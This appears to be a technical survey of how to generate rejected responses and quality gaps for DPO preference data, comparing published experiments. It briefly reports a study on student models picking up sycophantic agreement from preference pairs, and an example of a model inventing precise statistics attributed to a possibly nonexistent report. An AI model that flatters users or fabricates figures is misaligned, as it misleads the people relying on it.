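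SmolLM3's developers trained with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that controls whether each response becomes more or less likely, while DPO controls only the difference between them. According to BestHub, they used the APO-zero version, which suits chosen responses that are far better than the student's own. That assumption is reasonable here, because the student has 3B parameters and a 32B model wrote the chosen responses. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) credits APO-zero with gains of 15 to 20 percentage points over SFT on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. These figures are second-hand, and they combine the effect of the pairs with that of the algorithm. By contrast, the IFEval scores of Olmo 3's reasoning models fell after DPO on pairs from the same generators.

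By 2026, researchers had begun to look for side effects of the recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines whether a student model can pick up a habit of agreeing with users from pairs that have nothing to do with agreement. Its models include versions of Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained on Dolci Instruct DPO and on Qwen3 32B-over-0.6B pairs. The habit could spread this way because, when the larger model's response is always preferred, training rewards everything that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including traits that nobody meant to teach.

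## Rejected responses from a degraded model or degraded input

A developer can generate both responses with one model and, for the rejected one, degrade the model itself, the way it picks words or the information it receives. This avoids some of the unintended differences between a larger and a smaller model. As with a smaller model, the prompt does not ask for a bad answer.

How the model or input is degraded largely determines which mistakes appear in the rejected responses. The entries below are based on published examples and on how each method works, not on counts of mistakes.

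| Source of the rejected response | Typical fault | Fault it rarely produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | Bad habits that the student still has or recently lost | Errors that later training introduced |
| Model before instruction tuning | Ignoring the request, rambling, failing to stop | A well-organized answer with one mistake |
| High-temperature sampling | Random wrong words, then incoherence | The model's most firmly learned misconceptions |
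| Heavy compression | Repetition, unfinished answers, slips in reasoning | One particular fault chosen in advance, such as flattery |
| Missing context | A plausible guess | Misreading a passage that is there |
| Blurred or noised image | Wrong colors, vague descriptions, objects that merely tend to appear together | Bad reasoning about a clearly visible scene |

### Earlier checkpoints

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that takes rejected responses from the model's own checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Chen and colleagues started with a 7B model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of chat conversations, and took 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The dataset's answer was the chosen response and the model's own answer was the rejected one. The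 model trained on these pairs with a DPO-style loss then wrote the next round's rejected responses and became the next reference policy. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues added the previous round's pairs, so half of the rejected responses came from a checkpoint one round older than the student.

They describe the chosen responses as human data, but UltraChat's conversations came from OpenAI's models.

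| Stage | Average over 6 benchmarks | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| Another epoch of SFT instead | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |

Training the model to imitate the same dataset for longer lowered the average score, so the rejected responses clearly helped. The gains shrink with each round, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model reaching a limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Both changes limit how far the student moves from its previous state, so they caused part of the slowdown.

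There is a theoretical limit as well. Let $\pi_t$ be the model that writes the rejected responses and $p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of the chosen ones. If training reached its optimum, the next model would be

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.
$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $p_{\text{data}}$, so the student would imitate the source of the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches the same result for any DPO run whose rejected responses come from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10 and the optimum exaggerates every difference between the two sources, though real training stops far short of it. Once the model matches the data, the ratio is one and the model has nothing left to learn. If a student already writes better answers than those in its SFT dataset, the rejected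 response would be the better one in most pairs.

In one published example, a user asks how commuters in Southampton travel. The original model gives exact percentages that look invented, while the dataset's answer says that it has no current figures. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer includes the percentages. But after three rounds, the model still answers a question about economic growth in Horsham with forecasts to a tenth of a percent, which it attributes to a 2019 report that may not exist.

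In Chen and colleagues' experiments, extra epochs on the first round's pairs never reached the second round's score, which suggests that fresh rejected responses help. But the second round also had twice as many pairs and a newer reference policy, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of the checkpoint's age.

### Base models and high temperatures

Rejected responses can also come from the base model, before any SFT. Given a bare question, a base model may add more questions or continue the text as a forum thread. The student rarely does either after SFT, so DPO can separate the two responses by their form and teach nothing about their content. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, expected text written entirely by a base model to be too easy to reject, so they used the base model only to replace some of the words in a better model's answer. The discussion of missing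 context below covers their results.

Raising the temperature makes an ordinary model's word choices more random. Sampling at temperature $T$ picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $z_i$ is the logit the model gives that token. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the top token's logit is 15 higher than each of the others.

| Temperature | Probability of the best token |
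| --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 1.2 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.04% |

Real logits are less uniform, but the example shows how quickly text can go from nearly normal to gibberish. The useful range is narrow and differs between models.

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) labels summaries by how they were generated. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most likely one, and the rejected summary comes from random sampling. The sampling temperature was 5 for GPT-J, an older model, but only 1 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. A temperature of 1 is ordinary sampling, so the labels in those runs depend on the assumption that higher-probability summaries are better. The paper reports that training on these pairs improved faithfulness to the source text more than training on human preference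 pairs did.

The assumption fails when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. For example, if its most likely answer is a popular myth, beam search puts the myth in the chosen response, while a random sample may avoid it by chance.

### Compressed models

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Mild quantization changes a model's answers too little to produce useful rejected responses, so preferring the original model's answer on the basis of precision alone is nearly arbitrary. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) compared quantized models with the originals on the same prompts, using greedy decoding. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in meaning between their answers was 0.96 for 70B and 405B models and 0.95 for 8B models, although the wording varied more.

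*QUASAR* (2026), a paper on compression, reports that models quantized to 2 bits after training often give repetitive or incomplete answers. Its own method produces 2-bit models that repeat themselves no more than the originals. An AI judge still preferred the originals, by 0.30 for a 4B Qwen model and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from −1 to 1. Such a model might supply rejected responses that are fluent but moderately worse, though *QUASAR* does not test that use.

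Two other papers do use a quantized model's answers as rejected responses, both to repair the quantized model itself. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) pairs the quantized model's answers with the full-precision model's. It gives a theorem that the full-precision answer is at least as likely to be preferred, but the theorem assumes the full-precision model is the optimal policy, which makes its most likely answer the best one by definition. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) relies less on assumption because it pairs correct answers to math problems with incorrect ones from the quantized model.

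In both papers the student is the degraded model, so the rejected responses contain its own mistakes. A full-precision student may never make those mistakes. If so, it would learn less from the same pairs.

### Missing context

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice to give before moving out. The model writes the chosen response from the whole lease and the rejected one from a copy without the notice clause. In the rejected response, it answers that the tenant must give 30 days' written notice, because 30 days is common in leases. The answer is fluent and relevant but unsupported, much like what a model writes when it relies on its training instead of the document.

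The developer then attaches both answers to the full lease. The quality of the pair depends on what the clause says and how well the model read it. These cases are invented.

| Notice clause | Answer with the clause | Answer without it | Resulting pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days | 45 days | 30 days | Correctly labeled |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Both right, so the label is arbitrary |
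| 30 days for tenants, 60 for landlords | 60 days | 30 days | Inverted |
| 45 days | 45 days | "The lease doesn't say" | Correctly labeled, but discourages admitting that information is missing |

DPO scores only the text, not how the model arrived at it, so it treats a lucky guess the same as a supported answer. If 40% of the leases in a dataset specify 30 days, about 40% of the pairs may not differ in correctness. These pairs do limited harm when the wording also matches, since the shared text cancels in the update. A developer can remove them by comparing the numbers in the two responses.

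One can also edit the document so that the usual guess is wrong, for instance by changing 30 days to 45 before the model writes either answer. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses a related design in which the context contradicts real-world facts, the chosen response follows the context, and the rejected response follows the facts. Both responses come from templates, so the labels are reliable, but the rejected text isn't a mistake that a model actually wrote.

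The last case in the table needs a different remedy. The developer can add prompts that really lack the clause, with the admission as the chosen response and the guess as the rejected one. Yin and colleagues' pairs about missing tools use the same approach.

A guess can also be true but unsupported. Duong and colleagues give the example of a patient record that lists pneumonia and treatment with antibiotics. A summary that names the drug as amoxicillin is plausible and could even be accurate, but the record doesn't specify the drug. The summary is a legitimate rejected response for a developer who wants faithfulness, meaning that the input supports every statement.

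Duong and colleagues trained models to describe tables and summarize texts. They fine-tuned a base model on half of each dataset and built preference pairs from the other half, with the dataset's own answers as the chosen responses. They generated the rejected responses one token at a time. With probability $\alpha$, the next token came from the base model, which was given the answer so far but not the table or text. Otherwise it came from the fine-tuned model, which was given both. For example, the base model might add "a cold" after "a man with a cough due to", and the fine-tuned model would continue from there.

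Duong and colleagues compared the result with ordinary SFT on the full datasets. For Llama 2 7B, an automatic score of how well the source supports a summary rose from 56.3 to 65.1 on news articles and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical papers. Human annotators who judged the faithfulness of 125 table descriptions preferred the new model in 40% of cases and the SFT model in 15%, with ties in the rest. The news summaries overlapped less with the reference summaries (27.6, down from 34.9), but Duong and colleagues consider overlap a poor measure of faithfulness. A general assistant trained on Alpaca improved less, by about 2 points on both news articles and tables.

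### Damaged images

Models that read images can be given a damaged picture instead of an incomplete document. *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combined this with contrastive prompting in a method called STIC. LLaVA-v1.6, a 7B model, described 6,000 unlabeled photographs. A detailed step-by-step prompt produced the chosen descriptions. Half of the rejected descriptions came from misleading prompts, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." The other half came from ordinary prompts, but with the photographs' colors distorted or their resolution lowered.

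In their examples, distorted colors led the model to describe a skier's blue and yellow jacket, and the sky, as purple. Low resolution led it to leave open whether the person was skiing or snowboarding, and to mention motion blur. The colors are wrong for the original photograph, but the uncertain description is partly just cautious, and training against many like it could make a student sound more certain than it should.

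| Training of LLaVA-v1.6 | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| STIC with the chosen descriptions only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| STIC with both | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

The rejected descriptions added between 1.5 and 3.5 points. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7, but that gain also reflects a second round of fine-tuning and a step in which the model describes each image before answering. Deng and colleagues did not train on the two kinds of rejected description separately, so it is unknown how much the damaged images contributed.

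Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, tested noised images on their own as part of a method called POVID. To produce a rejected response, the model predicts the most likely next token at each position from a noisy image and the correct answer up to that point. The rejected response therefore stays close to the chosen one and differs mainly where the image mattered. The model generates new rejected responses throughout training, so they change as the model does.

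With noised images alone, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 50.4%. Accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, fell from 85.9 to 85.2, although Zhou and colleagues claim that the method helped on every benchmark. Their loss scores the rejected response with the noisy image as input, whereas ordinary DPO would use the clean one. Any benefit on clean images thus depends on transfer from noisy ones.

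### Control compared with model size

A model family comes in only a few sizes, so a developer who finds a 0.5B model too weak and a 1.5B model too strong may have nothing in between. Temperature, image noise and SCOPE's $\alpha$ can take any value. Checkpoint age can be adjusted almost as finely if the developer saves checkpoints often, but the number of bits can only be changed in coarse steps.

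SCOPE provides the clearest evidence of how such a setting affects the student. Duong and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and trained Llama 2 7B on the table descriptions from each value.

| Share of tokens from the base model | Likelihoods during training | Trained student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Chosen and rejected both fall | Repetitive text and lower scores |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Chosen holds steady, rejected falls | Most faithful |
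| High | Rejected falls abruptly | About the same as ordinary fine-tuning |

Summarization showed the same pattern. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that making the rejected response worse brings little further benefit once the contrast is sufficient, and the results at the high end fit this argument. In SCOPE, too much damage removed the benefit of moderate damage.

Zhou and colleagues show only how image noise changes the model's next word. When a caption mentions a knife and the picture also contains a plate, moderate noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate", and heavy noise makes the model output "pixel". They trained at only one noise level. Deng and colleagues did not compare mild with severe corruption either, and comparable tests for temperature and compression are hard to find.

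SCOPE's results at the low end of its range are hard to reconcile with SPIN's. At $\alpha = 0$, the fine-tuned model writes the whole rejected response and the dataset supplies the chosen one, nearly as in SPIN's first round. Yet SPIN's model gained 2.7 points, while SCOPE's began to repeat itself. The tasks may explain the difference. A fine-tuned model's one-sentence description of a table is often as good as the reference, so the model learns little from rejecting it, whereas a long chat reply is more likely to have real faults. If so, the right amount of degradation depends on how well the model already does the task without it.

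## Setting and measuring the quality gap

A developer who pairs a 3B model with a 1.5B model sets the average gap between the models, but does not control the gap between their answers to any one question. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats these gaps separately. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses, and the sample-level gap is the difference in quality within one pair.

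DPO trains on individual pairs, and the sample-level quality gap varies widely even when all the pairs come from the same two models. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the gap on that question is close to zero. On a long calculation the gap may be large, and sometimes the smaller model gives the better response.

Measuring either gap requires a scorer, such as an AI judge that rates a few hundred responses from each source. The difference between the two average scores estimates the generator-level gap. The differences within pairs show how much the gap varies from pair to pair and how often it is negative, meaning the pair is inverted.

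### From the average gap to the share of inverted pairs

The normal model that Yang and colleagues used for RLCD's opposed prompts also connects these two gaps. The qualities of the two responses are again independent and normally distributed, but with a standard deviation of $s$ instead of 1. If $g$ is the generator-level gap, the sample-level gap has mean $g$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so

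$$
P(\text{inverted}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).
$$

Geng and colleagues' GPT-4o judge agreed with the size label on 80.5% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. If the judge was always right, 19.5% of the pairs were inverted, which puts the gap $g$ at about $1.2s$. Reducing that share to 5% would require a gap of about $2.3s$.

| Generator-level gap | Inverted pairs | Pairs with a gap above $3s$ |
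| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.6s$ | 34% | 4% |
| $1.2s$ | 20% | 10% |
| $1.8s$ | 10% | 20% |
| $2.3s$ | 5% | 31% |
| $3.3s$ | 1% | 58% |

The cutoff for very easy pairs in the last column is arbitrary. Widening the gap from $1.2s$ to $2.3s$ removes three quarters of the inverted pairs but triples the number of very easy ones.

The share of inverted pairs depends on the spread $s$ as well as the average gap. On a five-point scale, an average gap of 0.55 gives 10% inverted pairs if $s$ is 0.3, and 31% if $s$ is 0.8. Switching to a smaller rejected model can also increase the spread, for instance if the new model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The labels then improve less than they would if only the gap had widened.

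The qualities of the two answers are probably not independent, because a hard question tends to lower both. Subtracting one quality from the other cancels this shared difficulty. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 80.5% agreement implies a gap of only $0.86s$, and reducing inverted pairs to 5% would require a gap of $1.64s$. The ratio between the two gaps is still about 1.9, so "nearly twice as wide" is a safer conclusion than either number.

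The judge's accuracy is harder to allow for. If GPT-4o picked the better response 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to model size, the true share of inverted pairs would be 12% instead of 19.5%. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. But a judge with 65% accuracy and independent errors could not agree with any set of labels more than 65% of the time. Either the judge was more accurate on these pairs, which is plausible because answers from models of different sizes are easier to tell apart, or it favored the larger models' responses in cases where people would not. In the second case, the true share could be higher than 19.5%.

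### Correcting the labels

Relabeling with GPT-4o barely changed the student's average, which was 63.4 with size labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, although one would expect relabeling to help if a fifth of the size labels are wrong.

The judge's labels did change some individual scores, raising TruthfulQA from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowering MATH from 42.6 to 40.6. The student's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were also about 200 characters longer, which lowered its score because the benchmark corrects for length. Geng and colleagues suspect that the judge prefers long responses. Relabeling corrected some of the errors that came from labeling by model size, but it also introduced errors made by the judge.

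Under the normal model with $g = 1.2s$, most inverted pairs are close in quality, which may also help explain the small effect. The rejected response is better by about $0.8s$ on average in these pairs, while the chosen response is better by about $1.7s$ in the others. Even perfect relabeling would raise the average sample-level gap only from $1.2s$ to $1.5s$.

Inverted pairs may do more harm at other training settings, because the settings Geng and colleagues used keep the weight on easy pairs from falling quickly.

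### The 21 Qwen pairings

Geng and colleagues also tested how wide the gap needs to be. Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, which makes 21 pairings. They built a dataset from each pairing, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

The student's average score rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 preference data followed the same trend, even though its developers built it differently.

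According to Geng and colleagues, the 3B-over-1.5B pairs lie beyond the 0.55 threshold. If their gap equals the $1.2s$ from the earlier arithmetic, then $s$ is at least 0.45 points, and reducing inverted pairs to 5% would take a gap of at least 1.05. Widening the gap therefore stopped helping while roughly a fifth of the labels still disagreed with the judge. At least for average benchmark scores, there is little reason to widen it further just to get cleaner labels.

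Some datasets did not follow the trend. Pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5B model and rejected answers from the 0.5B model improved the student less than their gap predicted, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the 1.5B model being much weaker than the student. Only the pairs of 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B made the student worse than it had been before training. The chosen answers can't fully explain the harm, because the same 72B answers helped when the rejected ones came from any of the four models smaller than 14B.

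In both harmful runs, the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. This explanation for the student's lower scores is a conjecture. Both likelihoods can fall in other DPO runs too, as they did when Cai and colleagues took rejected responses from a 3B model. A narrow gap also produces many inverted pairs, but these would explain a lack of improvement more easily than a drop in scores. One could test the conjecture by building pairs with an equally narrow gap from models close to the student's level.

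Geng and colleagues used the same 21 datasets to see how much the quality of the chosen response matters, comparing chosen models by the dataset that gave the best student for each. Results improved as the chosen model got stronger, until it was about as good as the student, and hardly improved after that. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen responses even beat SFT on the 72B model's answers. The largest model had six datasets to pick from and the 1.5B model had only one, so taking the best dataset should have favored the largest model. The leveling off is therefore probably real.

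### Stronger chosen models for a reasoning student

Lee and colleagues tested wider gaps on an 8B Nemotron model that reasons at length before answering, using math problems as prompts. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, while the chosen responses came from a different model in each run. GPT-OSS-120b rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning. The table shows the average gap on three of them: step coherence (whether each step follows from the last), factuality (whether the response sticks to the values and conditions in the problem) and signal-to-noise (how much of the text is relevant).

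| Chosen model | Step coherence | Factuality | Signal-to-noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

As the chosen model got stronger, the student's scores on science and coding tests rose, but its math scores barely changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student was already too good at math to gain much more. They conclude that developers should make the generator-level gap as wide as possible.

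The experiment can't support that advice by itself. The model that produced the rejected responses stayed the same, so the gap widened only when the chosen responses improved. The higher science and coding scores could come from the wider gap or from the quality of the chosen responses. A developer who widened the gap by switching to a worse model for the rejected responses might see no benefit.

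In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the gap between generators by having Nemotron-4B write both responses to 3,500 problems. They sorted the responses by whether the final answer was correct, then trained the student on each of the four combinations of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected responses. The student's average math score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct responses to incorrect ones helped most, and pairing two incorrect responses helped least. The score rose even when the student was trained to prefer incorrect responses to correct ones.

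Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That doesn't explain the incorrect-over-correct pairs well, since a solution with a wrong answer usually contains worse reasoning too. If training helps whichever response is labeled as better, part of the gain must come from something other than preferring the better response. The student may, for instance, have adapted to the format of the problems. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs from an 8B and a 3B Llama model, the student got worse.

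The results on science questions vary less, but the student scored higher when the rejected solution was wrong (57.3% and 57.1%) than when it was right (56.7% and 56.6%). This suggests that using wrong solutions as the rejected responses helps, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

Lee and colleagues also used the sample-level gap to select pairs. From 16,500 pairs that prefer s1-32B's responses to s1-3B's, they kept those with the widest gap on one aspect of reasoning at a time. Training on 5,000 selected pairs gave hard-math scores within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set, and training on 1,000 raised the score by up to 2.3 points over the untrained student. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently. However, they compared the selected pairs only with the full dataset and not with 5,000 random pairs, which might have done nearly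 as well.

### The case for better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the importance of the gap is overstated. The study also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so its results are easier than most to compare with those from the Qwen pairings. The researchers scored many responses to each prompt with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers by score. They then varied the tier of one response in the pair while keeping the other response fixed. The table shows their results for UltraFeedback prompts. The last column averages the paper's scores on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

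| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Moving the chosen response from the low tier to the best tier added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while moving the rejected response from the high tier to the worst tier added 2.9. On the five-benchmark average, the gains were 4.5 and 2.3 points, so the rejected response mattered about half as much as the chosen one. That is less than many developers would expect, but more than the paper's summary suggests. Pairing high-tier chosen responses with the worst rejected ones gave a slightly better average than pairing the best chosen responses with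 high-tier rejected ones, so a wider gap made up for weaker chosen responses. On a second, much smaller set of prompts, the quality of the rejected response made little consistent difference.

A further test separates the two effects better. In two comparisons, the chosen and rejected responses both improved, so the gap stayed about the same. In the other two, only the rejected responses changed.

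| Change | Size of change, in reward-model points | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better chosen responses, gap about 3.5 | 2.17 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, gap about 1.4 | 3.03 | 7.1 |
| Worse rejected responses, gap from 1.92 to 3.54 | 1.62 | 1.4 |
| Worse rejected responses, gap from 1.34 to 4.51 | 3.17 | 0.8 |

Each point of reward added to the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each point taken from the rejected responses raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. This is strong evidence against working to make rejected responses worse once the gap is reasonable. It is weaker evidence about very narrow gaps, because the smallest average gap in the comparison was 1.34.

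AlpacaEval 2 scores may overstate the difference. A reward model picked the tiers and an AI judge scored the benchmark, and both may favor the same style. With the gap at about 3.5, higher-quality chosen responses raised scores on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong, by only 0.7 points.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the student writes a fresh rejected response at every step. With a small $\beta$, the weight on each pair stays near one half, and the average contribution of the rejected responses is proportional to

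$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .
$$

The pushes away from individual rejected responses cancel, because the student samples each response with exactly the probability it assigns to it. Training is then approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

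The cancellation depends on the student writing the rejected responses. When they come from a smaller model, a damaged model or a bad prompt, the average is generally not zero, and training pushes the student away from whatever that source does unusually often. Constructed negatives may therefore still matter.

### The case for better rejected responses

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue that rejected responses are often so bad that the pairs soon contribute little to training. They propose fixing the prompts, since a vague instruction tends to produce useless answers. They had GPT-4o critique and rewrite the instructions that led to low-scoring responses, then sampled new pairs from the student.

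With DPO, the rewritten prompts raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.9% to 18.8% for an 8B Llama 3 student and from 13.0% to 14.6% for a 7B Mistral student. But clearer instructions improved both the best and the worst of the sampled responses, and the student also trained on different prompts. The gains may come entirely from improvements in the chosen responses. The argument about weights follows from the DPO formula, but these experiments don't test it separately.

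Judged labels also contain errors. In the study's check on 30 examples, the reward model's choice of the better response matched the human majority 71.4% of the time. That sample is too small to establish whether judged labels are more or less accurate than size labels, but developers shouldn't assume judged labels are correct.

### Selecting from many samples

A developer can sample many responses from one model and choose which two to pair, instead of changing the generators. This directly controls the quality gap within each pair, but it requires a scorer.

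*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a test in which a reward model scored 200 samples per prompt, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When the chosen response scored $\mu + 2\sigma$ and the rejected one $\mu + \sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of only 34.6%, even though the chosen response was among the model's best. The best pairing reached 48.2%, about 3 points more than the conventional method of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so the widest gap wasn't the best either.

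A pair can also be wide by one measure and narrow by another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compare the explicit margin, which is the difference in a reward model's scores, with the implicit margin, which comes from the student's own likelihoods. Earlier work had found that it helps to select pairs with large explicit margins or small implicit ones, but these rules often disagree about the same pair. Huang and colleagues combine them into one score:

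$$
M_{AP} = |m_{\text{explicit}}| - |m_{\text{implicit}}| .
$$

DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training starts, so the margin is instead computed from $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. A pair scores highly when the difference between the two responses is large under the reward model and close to zero under the student.

The absolute values guard against inverted pairs. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the student favored the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, which would make this one of the most attractive pairs in the dataset. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, the formula also lowers the score when the student strongly favors the wrong answer, so it can discard pairs that would correct the student's largest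 errors.

Huang and colleagues used the score to keep the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained with SimPO. These models beat those trained on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B and by 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B. Because both sets were the same size, this is better evidence for selecting pairs than the comparison of 5,000 pairs with 16,500.

Theoretical results conflict on the role of the student's own margin. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) concludes that training converges faster on pairs where both the reward and the student's probabilities show a large, consistent difference. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the pairs where the student is furthest from its target margin takes less than half as many steps as picking at random. Both analyses simplify the problem heavily and concern the speed of convergence, so neither establishes which pairs produce the best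 model from a fixed dataset.

Developers can also build the sample-level gap into the text. In *Learning from One Another*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a single model produce a solution with a planned fault. The solution may follow correct reasoning until it introduces a contradictory rule, stop too early, or support correct mathematics with an invented outside source. This method controls where the two responses differ, but a developer would still have to test how serious the fault should be.

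### Which results can be compared

These studies use "gap" for different measurements. A gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale can't be converted into reward-model points or into a difference in step coherence. We can still compare which parts of the pair each study changed.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geng and colleagues, pairings with the same chosen model | Rejected responses | Chosen responses, prompts, student |
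| *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, identical chosen responses | Rejected responses | Chosen responses, prompts, student |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worst tier rejected | Chosen responses and gap | Rejected responses, prompts, student |
| *Decomposing the Delta*, stronger chosen models | Chosen responses and gap | Rejected model, student |
| Huang and colleagues, top 40% against random | Which pairs the student sees | Source and number of pairs |
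| *Instruction Quality Matters* | Prompts and both responses | Student |

The first two rows are the most useful for choosing a source of rejected responses, because the chosen responses stay the same. Their results are also more consistent with each other than the papers' conclusions are. When the chosen responses came from a 72B model, taking the rejected ones from a model too close to it made the student worse, while taking them from any of the four smaller models made it better. When the gap was already clear, making the rejected responses worse while keeping the chosen ones identical added about a point on AlpacaEval 2.

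The third and fourth rows also agree with each other. In both, students generally improved as the chosen responses got better and the rejected ones stayed the same. *Decomposing the Delta* attributes the improvement to the wider gap, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* attributes it to the better chosen responses. Neither experiment can separate these explanations, because improving only the chosen responses also widens the gap. The tests with identical chosen responses can separate them, and their results favor the second explanation.

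The two studies' results conflict on whether it helps to use chosen responses that are better than the student's own. In the Qwen pairings, improving the chosen responses stopped helping once they were about as good as the student's, while in the tier experiments scores kept rising up to the best tier. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of this, since the largest gains in the tier experiments were on AlpacaEval 2. The lower tiers may also have been worse than what the student could write, in which case gains from moving above them would be consistent with both studies. Scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model would show where they fall among the tiers.

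Until someone does that, a developer has more reason to spend money on the chosen responses than on finding a worse source of rejected ones. The source of rejected responses needs to be clearly weaker than the source of chosen ones, and the developer can test whether a wider gap still helps by running a small trial with two or three candidate models.

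## Smaller-model answers against the student's own mistakes

A smaller model's answers contain a smaller model's mistakes, which may not be the ones the student makes. In the cupcake problem from Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answer forgets to count the two adults. A student that always counts them would seem to gain nothing from learning not to forget. This realism objection has three steps:

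1. DPO lowers the likelihood of the rejected response.
2. A capable student would rarely write a weaker model's mistakes.
3. Lowering the likelihood of text the student rarely writes changes little in what it does write.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SODA* that generic bad answers carry no information about what a particular student gets wrong, so training on them wastes effort on text the student would never produce. They favor sampling rejected responses from the student, since those contain mistakes it actually makes.

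### Evidence for using the student's own answers

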